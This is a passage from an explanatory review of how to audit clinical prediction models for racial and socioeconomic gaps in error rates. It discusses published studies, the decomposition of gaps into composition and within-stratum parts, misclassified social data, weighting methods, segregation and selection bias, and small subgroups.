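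They also looked at five groups of patients with diabetes: all of them, and those who were Black, over 75, female or not English-speaking. They concluded that social data can help some vulnerable groups. Their results include 405 comparisons between models with and without social data, covering calibration error, false-positive rate and recall (the share of true cases that the model catches). Adding social data significantly improved 19 of these results and significantly worsened 14. If social data made no difference, a 5% significance test would still produce about 20 significant results. For Black patients, seven results improved and seven worsened. The results for older patients were somewhat better, with five improvements and one worsening, but they only weakly support the conclusion.

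The failure to improve AUC is more convincing because it recurred in a different population. Yang and colleagues repeated the readmission task on 13,324 inpatients from All of Us, the national cohort, and got an AUC of 0.60 both with and without seven area measures. They suggest that area averages are too crude, and that once someone is critically ill, their current condition is more predictive than the circumstances that led to it.

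### False alarms by race and neighbourhood

Yang and colleagues compared the false-positive rates of their best readmission models by race, sex, age and five area measures, each divided into quartiles. The rates were higher for patients who were older, Black or female, and for patients from areas with low incomes, many public transport commuters or many adults who hadn't finished high school. The researchers describe no such pattern for the other two measures, the shares of non-citizens and of households receiving food stamps.

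False positives are the less important error for readmission by Roy and colleagues' reasoning. If a flag leads to a home visit, a group with more false positives receives more unneeded visits. It may also have fewer missed readmissions, because a model that gives a group higher scores flags more of its members, both those who will be readmitted and those who won't. Yang and colleagues interpret a high false-positive rate as a sign that a group will get the right diagnosis or intervention less often than others. That interpretation fits better when a flag leads to a harmful treatment than when it leads to an offer of extra support. Matos and colleagues, who include one of Yang's co-authors, accept false-positive rates only when they are reported with true-positive rates, but Yang and colleagues' group comparison reports only false-positive rates. The gaps could also come partly from differences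 in outcome rates between groups, as in the first section's example.

More broadly, Yang and colleagues claim that auditing by social conditions helps connect error gaps to the mechanisms behind them. In their main example, they suggest that patients in the quartile with the most public transport commuting probably don't own a car and so have trouble reaching care. They did not test this hypothesis and say it needs further work.

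The share of workers who commute by public transport is a weak stand-in for car ownership. An area enters the top quartile once this share reaches about 20%, so in many of these areas most workers may travel some other way. In Boston, a high share may just mean a station is nearby. Also, many intensive care patients are retired and don't commute.

Even if these patients do lack cars, it isn't obvious that they should have more false alarms. They might miss check-ups after discharge and become ill in ways the earlier record couldn't show. The model would then underestimate their risk, which gives no reason to expect extra false alarms. Or they might become just as ill as the model predicts but be unable to get back to the hospital, so a correct warning would count as a false alarm because the data show no readmission. Or years of poor access to care may have left them with more recorded illness,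 so that the model gives higher scores to the whole group, including people who stay well. The gap that Yang and colleagues found fits the last two explanations better than the first. A hospital would correct its outcome data if the second explanation were right, and might leave the model alone if the third were.

The social comparison raised a question that comparing by race alone would not have, about something a hospital can change, for example by paying for rides to appointments. Yang and colleagues describe their audit as covering intersectional subgroups, but its main figure divides patients by one attribute at a time. Two separate gaps can't show whether race or neighbourhood matters more. The area measures were only weakly correlated with race in these data, so the two sets of gaps probably involve partly different patients.

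### Where race gaps and social gaps agree

*Evaluating equity in performance* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) audited a model that predicts death within six months, so that staff can offer seriously ill patients palliative care. The audit used 58,464 hospital stays from 2017 at three urban hospitals. Black patients had a false-positive rate 6.0 percentage points lower than non-Hispanic white patients (95% interval 5.2 to 6.7) and a false-negative rate 4.9 points higher (2.3 to 7.8), so the model missed a larger share of the Black patients who went on to die. The gaps ran in the same direction for Hispanic patients, younger patients, patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and patients from poorer postcodes. The racial gap was the reverse of the one in Yang and colleagues' readmission audit.

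Accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct, was 5.1 points higher for Black patients. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for them. Most patients survive six months, so a model can raise its accuracy in a group just by flagging fewer people. Teeple and colleagues found no consistent differences in AUC or calibration. This combination resembles group B in the first section's example.

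Teeple and colleagues suspect that age contributes to the race gap, though they only call it a possible mechanism. Age had the second-largest effect in the model, and Black patients were younger than white patients by about a third of a standard deviation. A model that gives younger patients lower risks, correctly on average, will miss a larger share of the deaths among them. Age could also explain the insurance gap, because insurance type is related to age. Race gaps and social gaps can therefore appear together because both reflect a third attribute, even if neither causes the other.

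A study of pain after orthopaedic surgery has the most detailed published numbers on both race and social conditions. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 14,263 patients in Florida to predict whether their average pain the following day would exceed 4 out of 10. The model's AUC was 0.71. They published error rates for one reference group per attribute and ratios for the other groups, which lets readers calculate approximate rates for every group.

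| Group | Had high pain | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Other races | 68% | 68% | 10% |
| Least deprived third of areas | 53% | 39% | 31% |
| Middle third | 61% | 53% | 15% |
| Most deprived third | 68% | 69% | 9% |
| Private insurance | 61% | 66% | 13% |
| Medicaid, self-pay and other | 82% | 96% | 1% |
| Medicare | 51% | 33% | 36% |
| Younger adults (up to about 40) | 81% | 100% | 0% |
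| Middle-aged | 71% | 92% | 2% |
| Older adults (about 65 and over) | 46% | 29% | 48% |

Patients of other races and patients from deprived neighbourhoods both had more false positives and fewer missed cases. Medicare patients had the opposite pattern of errors from other publicly insured patients, probably because they are older. Age was by far the most important input to the model, which predicted high pain for every younger adult. Within each attribute, the false-positive rate rises with the share of patients who had high pain, as expected of a model that tracks those differences. The table therefore does not show why some groups reported more pain.

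The gap between the most and least deprived thirds is wider than the racial gap, but that doesn't make deprivation more important. Comparing the two ends of a scale and leaving out the middle usually gives a larger difference than comparing everyone above a cutoff with everyone below it. To rank attributes by the size of their gaps, an auditor needs to divide them in comparable ways, but race doesn't divide naturally into thirds.

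Davoudi and colleagues called the model biased when a group's rate, divided by the reference group's, fell outside 0.8 to 1.25, a rule borrowed from hiring. By that rule, the model failed on race only for false positives, and they concluded that it was biased against patients who weren't white. But it missed 20% of high-pain cases among white patients and 10% among the others. This difference passed because they compared the shares caught, 80% and 90%, whose ratio is 1.13. The ratio of the shares missed is about 0.5, which would have failed. They suggest that such a model could prompt doctors to plan a nerve block before surgery. Missed cases matter a great deal for that use, and the model did worst for older patients, Medicare patients and patients from the least deprived areas.

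### Where they diverge

A model's errors can differ much more by race than by social condition. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a model that warns staff in a children's intensive care unit of critical deterioration. The model caught 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients, but 76% among privately insured patients and 71% among those on Medicaid. An audit by insurance alone would have found only a small gap. The paper concludes that the model was fair because no difference was statistically significant (*P* = .07 for the gap between Black and white patients). That conclusion is too strong, because the confidence interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, and the data therefore fit anything from no gap to a very large one.

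A study of breathing support shows the opposite problem, social gaps that change direction from task to task. In *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients*, Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues (2025) used the same linked Boston data as Yang and colleagues, but this study is separate from the chest X-ray audit described earlier. One model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict more than 14 days on a ventilator. Another used five days of data to predict successful weaning, meaning that the patient comes off the ventilator and neither dies nor needs it again within seven days. The best version of each model had an AUC of about 0.78.

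They compared groups on the share of patients flagged, recall, and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged). They split each of eight area measures into high and low halves, and summarised the results by naming the group each model favoured.

| Attribute | Favoured for long ventilation | Favoured for weaning |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Non-white | Non-white |
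| English | Non-speakers | Non-speakers |
| Sex | Women | Men |
| Age | Younger | Older |
| Area employment | High | High |
| Public assistance or food stamps | High | Low |
| Distance to a medical-surgical intensive care unit | Near | Far |
| Heavy drinking | Low | Low |
| Smoking | Low | High |
| Spending on students | High | Low |
| Electric heating | High | High |
| Firearm deaths | Few | Many |

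The racial gap had the same direction for both tasks, but the gaps for five of the eight area measures reversed. If the models generally performed worse for patients from poor neighbourhoods, one would expect more consistency, although the two outcomes are different enough that some reversals are unsurprising. Chance is another likely reason. The researchers tested on 20% of their patients, about 990 for ventilation and 470 for weaning, so splitting the weaning patients in half by an area measure left only about 235 in each group.

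The word "favoured" is also hard to interpret. A model that flags a larger share of a group usually has higher recall and lower specificity for that group, so the group can do well on one measure and badly on another. It is unclear whether a patient benefits when a model correctly predicts a long time on a ventilator, since that depends on what doctors do with the warning. Moukheiber and colleagues set the threshold where the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by the most, a statistical convention that doesn't account for the harm each kind of error causes.

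Racial gaps in error rates can differ between types of the same disease. In the Florida heart failure study, Yeh and colleagues compared false-negative rates in the two main types of the condition. Among patients whose hearts pump out a normal share of their blood with each beat, the rate for Black patients was 0.78 times the rate for white patients. Among those whose hearts pump out a reduced share, the rate for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times the white rate. Pooling the two types could have hidden both differences. The study's fairness results compare patients by race and ethnicity, not by social conditions.

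Other 2026 audits on real patients also leave social conditions out of the comparison. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares people treated for opioid addiction by race, ethnicity and age. A false positive there is a patient who the model predicts will drop out but who would have stayed, and the paper raises the risk that clinics will waste limited help on such patients. A clinic would also need error rates by income or insurance to judge whether the model fails people who can't afford to keep attending.

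*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) audits a 30-day mortality model on 9,806 patients from MIMIC-IV. AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups and from 0.85 to 0.95 across age groups, with the lowest value among patients aged 80 or over. Calibration was off by more than 2 percentage points for Black patients and by 3 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race, so the researchers marked both groups for recalibration before any use. The audit has no breakdown by income, schooling or neighbourhood, although social data linked to MIMIC-IV had existed for three years.

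## Crossing race with social conditions to separate them

Yang and colleagues found gaps by race and by neighbourhood in their readmission model's false alarms. They didn't compare Black and white patients from the same kind of area, which an auditor has to do to find out whether one gap explains the other.

A hypothetical example shows why that comparison is needed. A hospital has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients who were not readmitted within 30 days, so every flag is a false alarm. Of the Black patients, 700 live in deprived areas, compared with 200 of the white patients. The model flags 24% of the Black patients and 14% of the white patients. It also flags 30% of the patients from deprived areas and 10% of those from elsewhere. These four rates would result if race made no difference within either kind of area, but also if the model flagged 27% of Black and 40% of white patients in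 deprived areas, and 17% of Black and 7.5% of white patients elsewhere.

To find out which is true, the auditor has to calculate a false-positive rate for each of the four combinations of race and neighbourhood. Patients who share a social condition, such as living in a deprived area, form a stratum.

### Splitting the gap in two

The table gives three versions of the hospital. White patients have the same rates in all of them.

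| False-positive rate | Black, deprived areas | Black, elsewhere | White, deprived areas | White, elsewhere | All Black | All white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race makes no difference within areas | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Black patients have 6 points more everywhere | 36% | 16% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 14% | 16 points |
| Black patients have 10 points more, in deprived areas only | 40% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 31% | 14% | 17 points |

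When race makes no difference within areas, the false-alarm rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24% for Black patients and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% for white patients. The 10-point gap exists only because a larger share of Black patients live in areas where the false-alarm rate is higher. The composition part of a gap is the share due to groups having different social mixes. The within-stratum part is the share that remains between patients in the same social stratum, which is zero here.

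To split a gap that contains both parts, the auditor calculates the error rate Black patients would have if the model erred as often for them as for white patients from the same kind of area. In this hospital that rate is 24%. If Black patients' error rate is in fact 6 points higher in each kind of area, their overall rate is 0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 16% = 30%. The 10 points between white patients' 14% and the calculated 24% are due to composition, and the 6 points between 24% and 30% are due to differences within strata.

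Write *b* and *w* for the shares of Black and white patients who live in a stratum, and *B* and *W* for their false-positive rates there. Adding up over all strata,

gap = Σ (*b* − *w*)*W* + Σ *b*(*B* − *W*)

where the first sum is the composition part and the second is the within-stratum part. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists later used a regression version of it to study the wage gap between men and women.

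A gap that comes entirely from composition can still be unfair. Black patients in the first row get 100 more false positives per 1,000 people than white patients do, and discrimination in housing is one reason so many of them live in deprived areas. The model may also be at fault. If a better model cut the false-positive rate in deprived areas from 30% to 15% for everyone, the racial gap would shrink from 10 points to 2.5 without any change in where people live.

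The within-stratum part includes the effects of anything else that differs between Black and white patients in the same kind of area, such as age or the quality of their records, so it does not measure the effect of race alone either. The same is true of any racial difference left after adjustment.

A social condition can have a large effect on errors yet explain none of the racial gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes this point about poverty. Race may strongly predict who is poor, while a change in the country's racial mix explains little of the change in poverty between two years. In the invented hospital, if 45% of both racial groups lived in deprived areas, the composition part would be zero, although the model would still raise three times as many false alarms there. If the shares of Black and white patients in deprived areas differed by 10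 percentage points instead of 50, the composition part would be 2 points. This probably also limits how much neighbourhood can explain in the Boston data, where Yang and colleagues found only weak correlations between race and their area measures.

### When the split depends on the standard

The split is less clear when Black patients have extra false alarms only in deprived areas. The gap is then 31% − 14% = 17 points. An auditor who uses Black patients' social mix as the standard, as in the formula above, finds 0.7 × 10 = 7 points within strata and 10 points of composition. But the auditor could equally use white patients' mix:

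gap = Σ (*b* − *w*)*B* + Σ *w*(*B* − *W*)

This gives 0.2 × 10 = 2 points within strata and 0.5 × 30 = 15 points from composition. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 5 points because the extra false alarms occur in the areas where more Black patients live, so those 5 points (0.5 × 10) depend on both the difference in mix and the difference in rates.

| Standard | Composition part | Within-stratum part |
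|---|---|---|
| Black patients' mix (70% deprived) | 10 | 7 |
| White patients' mix (20% deprived) | 15 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Mix weighted towards strata common in both groups (42% deprived) | 12.8 | 4.2 |

The within-stratum part has a different meaning under each of the two main standards. With Black patients' mix, it is how far their false-positive rate would fall if the model erred for them as often as for white patients from similar areas. With white patients' mix, it is how far white patients' rate would rise if the model erred for them as often as for Black patients from similar areas. The first measure, 7 points, is the relevant one for an audit of harm to Black patients.

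Averaging leaves no remainder to explain, and the Census Bureau manual prefers decompositions without an interaction term because they are easier to interpret. But the 4.5 points doesn't correspond to anything that happens to a patient. The last row uses a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method compares groups on a mix of strata that gives most weight to those common in both. Whichever standard an auditor picks, it makes sense to publish the four original rates too, because none of the rows above shows that the gap outside deprived areas is zero.

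### When the social data are wrong

So far the auditor has known exactly who lives in a deprived area. Suppose now that race makes no difference within areas, but errors in the hospital's address data put a random 20% of patients in the wrong kind of area. Of the 700 Black patients from deprived areas, the records list 560 correctly and 140 as living elsewhere. Of the 300 Black patients from other areas, the records list 60 as living in deprived areas.

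| | Recorded as deprived | Of these, really deprived | False alarms | Recorded as elsewhere | Of these, really deprived | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 620 | 560 (90%) | 174 (28%) | 380 | 140 (37%) | 66 (17%) |
| White | 320 | 160 (50%) | 64 (20%) | 680 | 40 (6%) | 76 (11%) |

The 174 false alarms are 30% of 560 patients plus 10% of 60, and the other cells are calculated the same way. Black patients now appear to have a false alarm rate 8 points higher than white patients in areas recorded as deprived and 6 points higher elsewhere. Recording errors create both gaps. The errors are equally common in both races, but most Black patients live in deprived areas, so a Black patient recorded as deprived probably is, while half of the white patients recorded as deprived are misclassified. Each recorded stratum therefore has different proportions of truly deprived patients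 in the two races.

| Patients in the wrong stratum | False gap, recorded deprived | False gap, recorded elsewhere | Points of the 10-point gap that appear within strata (Black mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An error rate of 20% is modest for social data. In Cottrell and colleagues' clinics, the type of tract was misleading for 40% of patients with social problems and 57% of those without. Suppose that only a patient's own hardship affects the false-positive rate, raising it from 10% to 30%, and that 70% of Black and 20% of white patients have it. The overall racial gap would be 10 points. If an auditor used the type of tract in place of hardship, with those error rates in both races, the gaps within the two recorded strata would be 10.0 and 9.9 points. Adjusting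 for the tract would remove almost none of the gap, and the auditor would wrongly attribute it to race instead of hardship.

Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997), in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites*, used simulations and published examples to show that poor adjustment for socioeconomic status makes race look like an independent cause of ill health. They identified four sources of this bias: measurement error, broad categories, area averages used for individuals, and indicators that mean different things in different groups, such as income, since groups with equal incomes can have unequal wealth. All four can bias an audit that uses neighbourhood quartiles.

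Broad categories can even make it seem that only deprived Black patients fare worse. Suppose deprived areas come in two kinds, with false-positive rates of 50% and 20% regardless of race. If two thirds of deprived Black patients and one third of deprived white patients live in the areas with the higher rate, the overall rates are 40% for deprived Black patients and 30% for deprived white patients, as in the third version of the hospital. The gap would disappear if an auditor split the deprived areas into these two kinds.

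Misrecording also makes it harder to tell where a real gap lies. *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) found that such errors distort how much an association appears to vary between strata. In the version with a real 10-point gap in deprived areas and none elsewhere, putting 20% of patients in the wrong stratum would produce apparent gaps of 17 points in deprived areas and 10 points elsewhere, and the auditor would conclude that Black patients had more false alarms everywhere.

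Adjusting for a flawed measure is usually still better than not adjusting. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved that the adjusted result lies between the unadjusted result and the true one under certain conditions. The measure must have two categories, its errors must be equally common whatever the patient's exposure and outcome, and the confounder must change the outcome in the same direction in both groups. The proof concerns the effect of a treatment, but the arithmetic is the same for comparing races. In the example, the adjusted gap of 7.4 points lies between the unadjusted gap of 10 and the true gap of 0.

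When a condition fails, the adjusted result can be further from the truth than the unadjusted one. In Ogburn and VanderWeele's counterexample, the confounder raised risk in one group and lowered it in the other. The true risk ratio was 1.246 and the unadjusted one 1.244, but adjusting for a misrecorded version of the confounder gave 1.203. They also proved that the requirement about direction is unnecessary if the analyst standardises to the exposed group's mix, which is another reason to use Black patients' mix in an audit of harm to Black patients. For measures with more than two categories, they cite work by Brenner in which adjustment increased the bias or reversed its direction, so an auditor who uses income quartiles can't rely on the guarantee.

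Errors that are more common in one race can make the gap between races appear to change direction from one stratum to another. If the hospital put 20% of Black patients but no white patients in the wrong stratum, Black patients' false alarm rate would appear to be 2 points lower than white patients' in deprived areas and 7 points higher elsewhere.

### Many social conditions at once

A patient's circumstances include more than whether their area is deprived. Ten yes-or-no conditions would create 1,024 strata, most with few patients or none. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by weighting patients instead of sorting them. Their method, which builds on the work of Cai and colleagues, takes four steps:

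1. Choose the variable or set of variables to hold fixed, called the control.
2. Fit a second model that estimates, from the control, the probability that a patient belongs to the group under audit.
3. Give every patient in the data, whatever their group, that probability as a weight. The weighted population then has the same mix of the control as the group.
4. Subtract the model's error rate in the weighted population from its unweighted error rate in the group.

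If the difference is close to zero, the group's error rate is about what we would expect from how its members are distributed across the levels of the control variable. If not, something other than the control variable is involved.

In the invented hospital, with deprivation as the control, 700 of the 900 patients in deprived areas are Black, so each of the 900 gets a weight of 7/9. Elsewhere, 300 of the 1,100 patients are Black, so each of the 1,100 gets a weight of 3/11. The weights add up to 700 in deprived areas and 300 elsewhere, the same split as among Black patients. If race makes no difference within areas, the weighted population has a false-positive rate of 24%, the same as the rate for Black patients, so the difference is zero.

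In an example where Black patients' false-positive rate is 6 points higher than white patients' both in deprived areas and elsewhere, the method returns a gap of only 2.2 points. The rate for Black and white patients combined is 34.7% in deprived areas and 11.6% elsewhere. Weighting these rates by the share of Black patients in each type of area gives 27.8%, which is 2.2 points below Black patients' actual rate of 30%. The difference is small because Black patients make up most of the weighted population, so the method largely compares them with themselves. An auditor can use the method to test whether a gap remains, but shouldn't report 2.2 points as the gap between Black and white patients.

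The auditor can recover the 6 points by weighting only the white patients, giving each one from a deprived area a weight of 7/2 and each one from elsewhere 3/8. The 200 white patients from deprived areas then count as 700. Pfohl and colleagues warn that ratios like these can become extreme, so that a few unusual patients largely determine the result. They prefer weights that are probabilities because these can't exceed 1.

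Cai and colleagues instead deal with extreme weights by training a classifier to tell two populations apart and giving the most weight to people it can't confidently place in either. They developed the method to explain why a model does worse in a new place, such as an employment model whose accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, to 61% in Maryland. The method splits the drop into three terms. Two reflect differences in the mix of people, and the third compares people with the same characteristics within the shared population. For the hospital with extra false alarms only in deprived areas, the two terms for mix are 4.3 and 8.5 points and the third is 4.2, which gives the last row of the earlier table.

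Researchers can also estimate which variables contribute most to a gap in a model's performance. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) does this for a readmission model, using 3,750 observations each from general patients and patients with heart failure. The model's accuracy was 70% in the first group and 53% in the second, and the drop came mainly from differences in the mix of patients. Diagnoses of drug-induced or toxic conditions, and of mental and substance use disorders in remission, contributed most. For a second model, which predicts who has health insurance, accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, and income mattered significantly more than any other variable. Neither comparison is between races, but an auditor could use the same method to compare racial groups.

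### Why the best possible model still has unequal errors

Even a very good model will generally have a gap in false-positive rates for an auditor to decompose. Of 100 patients with a true risk of 60%, 40 will stay well, and even the best possible risk estimate can't identify which 40. If the hospital flags everyone above 50%, all 40 are false alarms. A group's false-positive rate therefore depends on what share of the members who stay well had a high risk, and that share usually differs between groups with different living conditions.

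Pfohl and colleagues describe outcome shift and presentation shift, besides the covariate shift and label shift introduced in the first section. The table lists the results they derive for the best possible model that doesn't use race as an input.

| | What is the same in every group | What differs | Calibrated in every group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The risk that goes with a given chart | The mix of charts | Yes | Not in general |
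| Outcome shift | The mix of charts | The risk that goes with a given chart | Not in general | Not in general |
| Label shift | How the disease appears in charts | How common the disease is | Not in general | Yes |
| Presentation shift | How common the disease is | How the disease appears in charts | Not in general | Not in general |

Covariate and outcome shift suit prognostic models, where factors recorded in the chart, such as smoking or blood pressure, help cause the later event. Label and presentation shift suit diagnostic models, where the disease causes the findings in the chart, as pneumonia causes a fever. The diagrams behind the table assume that some unobserved factor, which differs between groups, affects the chart or the outcome. They don't treat race as a direct cause of anything.

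In the first section's example of unstable housing, Black patients had a higher average risk than other patients with the same chart. This is outcome shift, and matching patients on their charts doesn't remove it.

Presentation shift could arise if a disease affects 20% of people in each of two groups but causes its typical symptom in 80% of sick patients in the first group and 50% in the second. A model that flags everyone with the symptom would miss 20% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second. Collecting data on more patients of the same kind wouldn't help, but a test that detects the atypical cases might.

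Using race as an input makes the best model calibrated in every group under all four shifts. It doesn't equalise the error rates, and under label shift it makes error rates that were equal unequal. In the first section's example of label shift, a positive test meant a 71% chance of disease in one group and a 48% chance in the other. If the model uses group membership, a hospital that flags patients whose predicted risk is above 50% will flag patients who test positive in the first group and nobody in the second.

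Real populations usually differ in several of these ways at once. Pfohl and colleagues call these combinations complex shifts. Under them, calibration is guaranteed only if the model uses group membership, and equal error rates are not guaranteed even then.

### What independence tests add

If equal error rates are the wrong thing to expect, an auditor can use weighted evaluation to check whether a gap is larger than it should be, because it also tests conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among patients with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. When the difference in step 4 is clearly not zero, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that race is independent of the model's scores and the outcomes, given the control.

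The meaning of the result depends on the control:

- **The model's inputs.** For a model that doesn't use race, a difference means that race carries information about the outcome that isn't in the inputs. The covariate shift assumption is then false, and the auditor should look for missing inputs or faulty labels.
- **The recorded outcome.** Weighting on the outcome should remove the gap under label shift, if the model doesn't use race. A remaining difference counts against label shift.
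- **The model's score.** A difference means that the same score goes with different risks in different groups. This needs only scores, outcomes and group membership, so a hospital could run it on a vendor's model without seeing how the model works.

Pfohl and colleagues cover only these three controls. An auditor can use income or insurance instead, as in the invented hospital, but then has to give a separate reason to expect those variables to account for the whole gap.

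Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two groups can have the same average error for offsetting reasons and a small audit can miss a real difference by chance. Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same true risk whatever their race. Any model that doesn't use race also gives them the same prediction, so it passes when the control is its inputs, however poorly it fits. Suppose a developer trained a model mostly on patients from wealthy areas and it predicts badly everywhere else. If Black patients more often live elsewhere, weighting on the inputs would attribute the whole racial gap to the groups' different mix of inputs, although better training data would have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave separating poor fit from unavoidable error to future work.

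They tested the theory on simulated data in which they knew how the groups differed. For each setting they generated 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 and evaluated them on the other 20,000. They compared models that didn't use group membership, models that did, and separate models for each group. Adding group membership generally improved predictions, except under covariate shift or where the input almost revealed the group. Net benefit improved, but sensitivity and specificity didn't reliably improve, because one often rose as the other fell. This supports judging a model by a measure that combines both kinds of error.

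Weighted evaluation also gave the expected results. For models that did not use group membership, weighting on the input removed the gap under covariate shift, and weighting on the outcome removed it under label shift. This confirms that the method works with 20,000 test patients, one input and two groups, but most clinical audits have far fewer patients and many more inputs.

The researchers then used California census records, for which the true causes of disparities are unknown. One model predicted which of about 950,000 workers earned more than $50,000 a year. The other predicted which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The base rates differed widely between groups. Among the workers, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. Among the people on low incomes, 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

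For income, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly, and differences in inputs such as education, occupation and hours worked explained more of the differences in performance. For public insurance, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences in performance. Adding race and ethnicity helped nearly every group, and without them the same score corresponded to different probabilities of coverage in nearly every group. So something related to race and ethnicity affects who has public insurance, beyond age, disability, citizenship, income and the other inputs, but the test can't identify it. A hospital that got this result for a readmission model would know that its inputs were incomplete or its labels uneven, but would have to investigate further to find out which.

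### When groups barely overlap

All of these methods compare Black and white patients in similar circumstances, which is impossible if such patients don't exist. Messer, Oakes and Mason (2010), in *Effects of Socioeconomic and Racial Residential Segregation on Preterm Birth*, found this problem in two North Carolina counties. They studied 31,715 births and sorted the counties' 158 census tracts into quarters by deprivation and by the share of Black residents. No tract was in both the least deprived quarter and the quarter with the highest share of Black residents, and only one was in both the most deprived quarter and the quarter with the lowest share.

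A standard regression still produced estimates for the empty combinations by extending trends from the tracts that existed. The confidence intervals showed little sign of the missing data. In Wake County, the researchers measured precision by dividing the upper limit of each interval by the lower limit. In the combinations with many Black residents, the ratio for white women was 1.6 both at low deprivation, where there were no tracts, and at high deprivation, where there were 20. For Black women, the ratios were 3.6 and 2.8, respectively. Messer and colleagues argue that more data wouldn't solve the problem, because segregation keeps the combinations empty. An auditor should therefore count the patients in every combination before fitting any model.

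Weighted evaluation fails less visibly. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 Black patients in the invented hospital lived in deprived areas, compared with 20 of the 1,000 white patients, and that the false-positive rate in those areas was 40% for Black patients and 30% for white patients. The combined rate there would be 39.8%, because nearly all the patients in those areas are Black. Black patients' own rate would then differ from the weighted rate by only 0.2 points, and the auditor might conclude that deprivation explained the gap, even though the rates for Black and white patients in the same areas differed by 10 points.

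Pfohl and colleagues describe the same failure for charts. When a chart almost reveals a patient's group, a model can effectively use group membership without having it as an input. Weighting on the chart then appears to explain any gap, whichever shift produced it. This becomes more likely as an auditor adds social detail to the control, because address, insurance, language and income together may predict race very well. An auditor can check for this problem by looking at the weights from step 2. If most are close to 0 or 1, the groups have too little in common for the comparison to mean much.

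The shared-population method of Cai and colleagues is more cautious because it concentrates on people who could belong to either group. But in the segregated hospital, its result would depend heavily on 20 white patients in deprived areas and 20 Black patients elsewhere. That result would be imprecise, and it might not apply to the 980 Black patients who raised the concern, because it would describe people who are unusual for their group.

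### When selection is unknown

Selection into the data can create a racial gap within a stratum even if the auditor has perfect social data and plenty of overlap. Suppose that in the city's deprived areas the model would wrongly flag 30 of every 100 healthy patients of either race. The hospital's data include all of these healthy patients except half of the Black patients the model wouldn't flag, perhaps because they lack insurance and stay away unless they are very ill. The false-positive rate in the data is still 30% among white patients, but among Black patients it is 30 of 65, or 46%. Crossing race with deprivation would show a 16-point gap that doesn't exist in the city.

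The first section's warning about calibration outside the data applies when selection depends on the outcome together with race or the inputs. Other kinds of selection harm the best possible model less. If selection depends only on the inputs and race, as here, that model remains calibrated for the whole population if it uses race, although its error rates may change. If selection depends only on the outcome, the best possible model that uses race gives the wrong risks outside the data, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group.

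Pfohl and colleagues simulated both kinds of selection by outcome. In one simulation, 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it entered the training data, whatever their group. A person with a true risk of 30% would appear to have a risk of 46% in either group. In another, 80% of people without the outcome entered, along with 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. A person with the same true risk would appear to have a risk of 21% in the first group and 12% in the second. Something similar could happen in a hospital's data if, among patients who got worse after discharge, those of one race more often went elsewhere and dropped out of the records.

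An auditor who doesn't know the selection rates can still try several plausible ones. In the example from the city's deprived areas, if 90% of the unflagged Black patients entered the data instead of half, the false gap would be about 2 points instead of 16. If the observed gap remains at every rate that local clinicians consider realistic, selection probably doesn't explain all of it. Otherwise, the hospital needs data on the patients it didn't admit before it can interpret the gap.

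## Telling a real subgroup gap from chance

The invented hospital in the previous section had exact error rates for every combination of race and neighbourhood. An auditor working from real records can only estimate these rates, and every attribute added to the comparison divides the same patients into smaller groups, or cells. A large gap can easily arise by chance in a small cell.

Subgroups shrink quickly when an audit combines several characteristics. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) audited a readmission model on a sample of 5,000 US hospital patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Combining race, sex and age produced 32 subgroups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. A false-negative rate is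 calculated only from patients who had the outcome, so if 10% of patients are readmitted, the rate for a subgroup of 25 is based on two or three people.

A dataset large enough to build a model can still be too small to audit it. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of a kidney injury model for which a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

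Researchers often drop small subgroups or merge them into an "other" category. For instance, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, which corrects models for intersectional subgroups, used only race, ethnicity and sex, and left out groups below 0.1% of the population. This avoids meaningless estimates, but it can remove the patients the auditor was most worried about.

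### The smallest gap an auditor can detect

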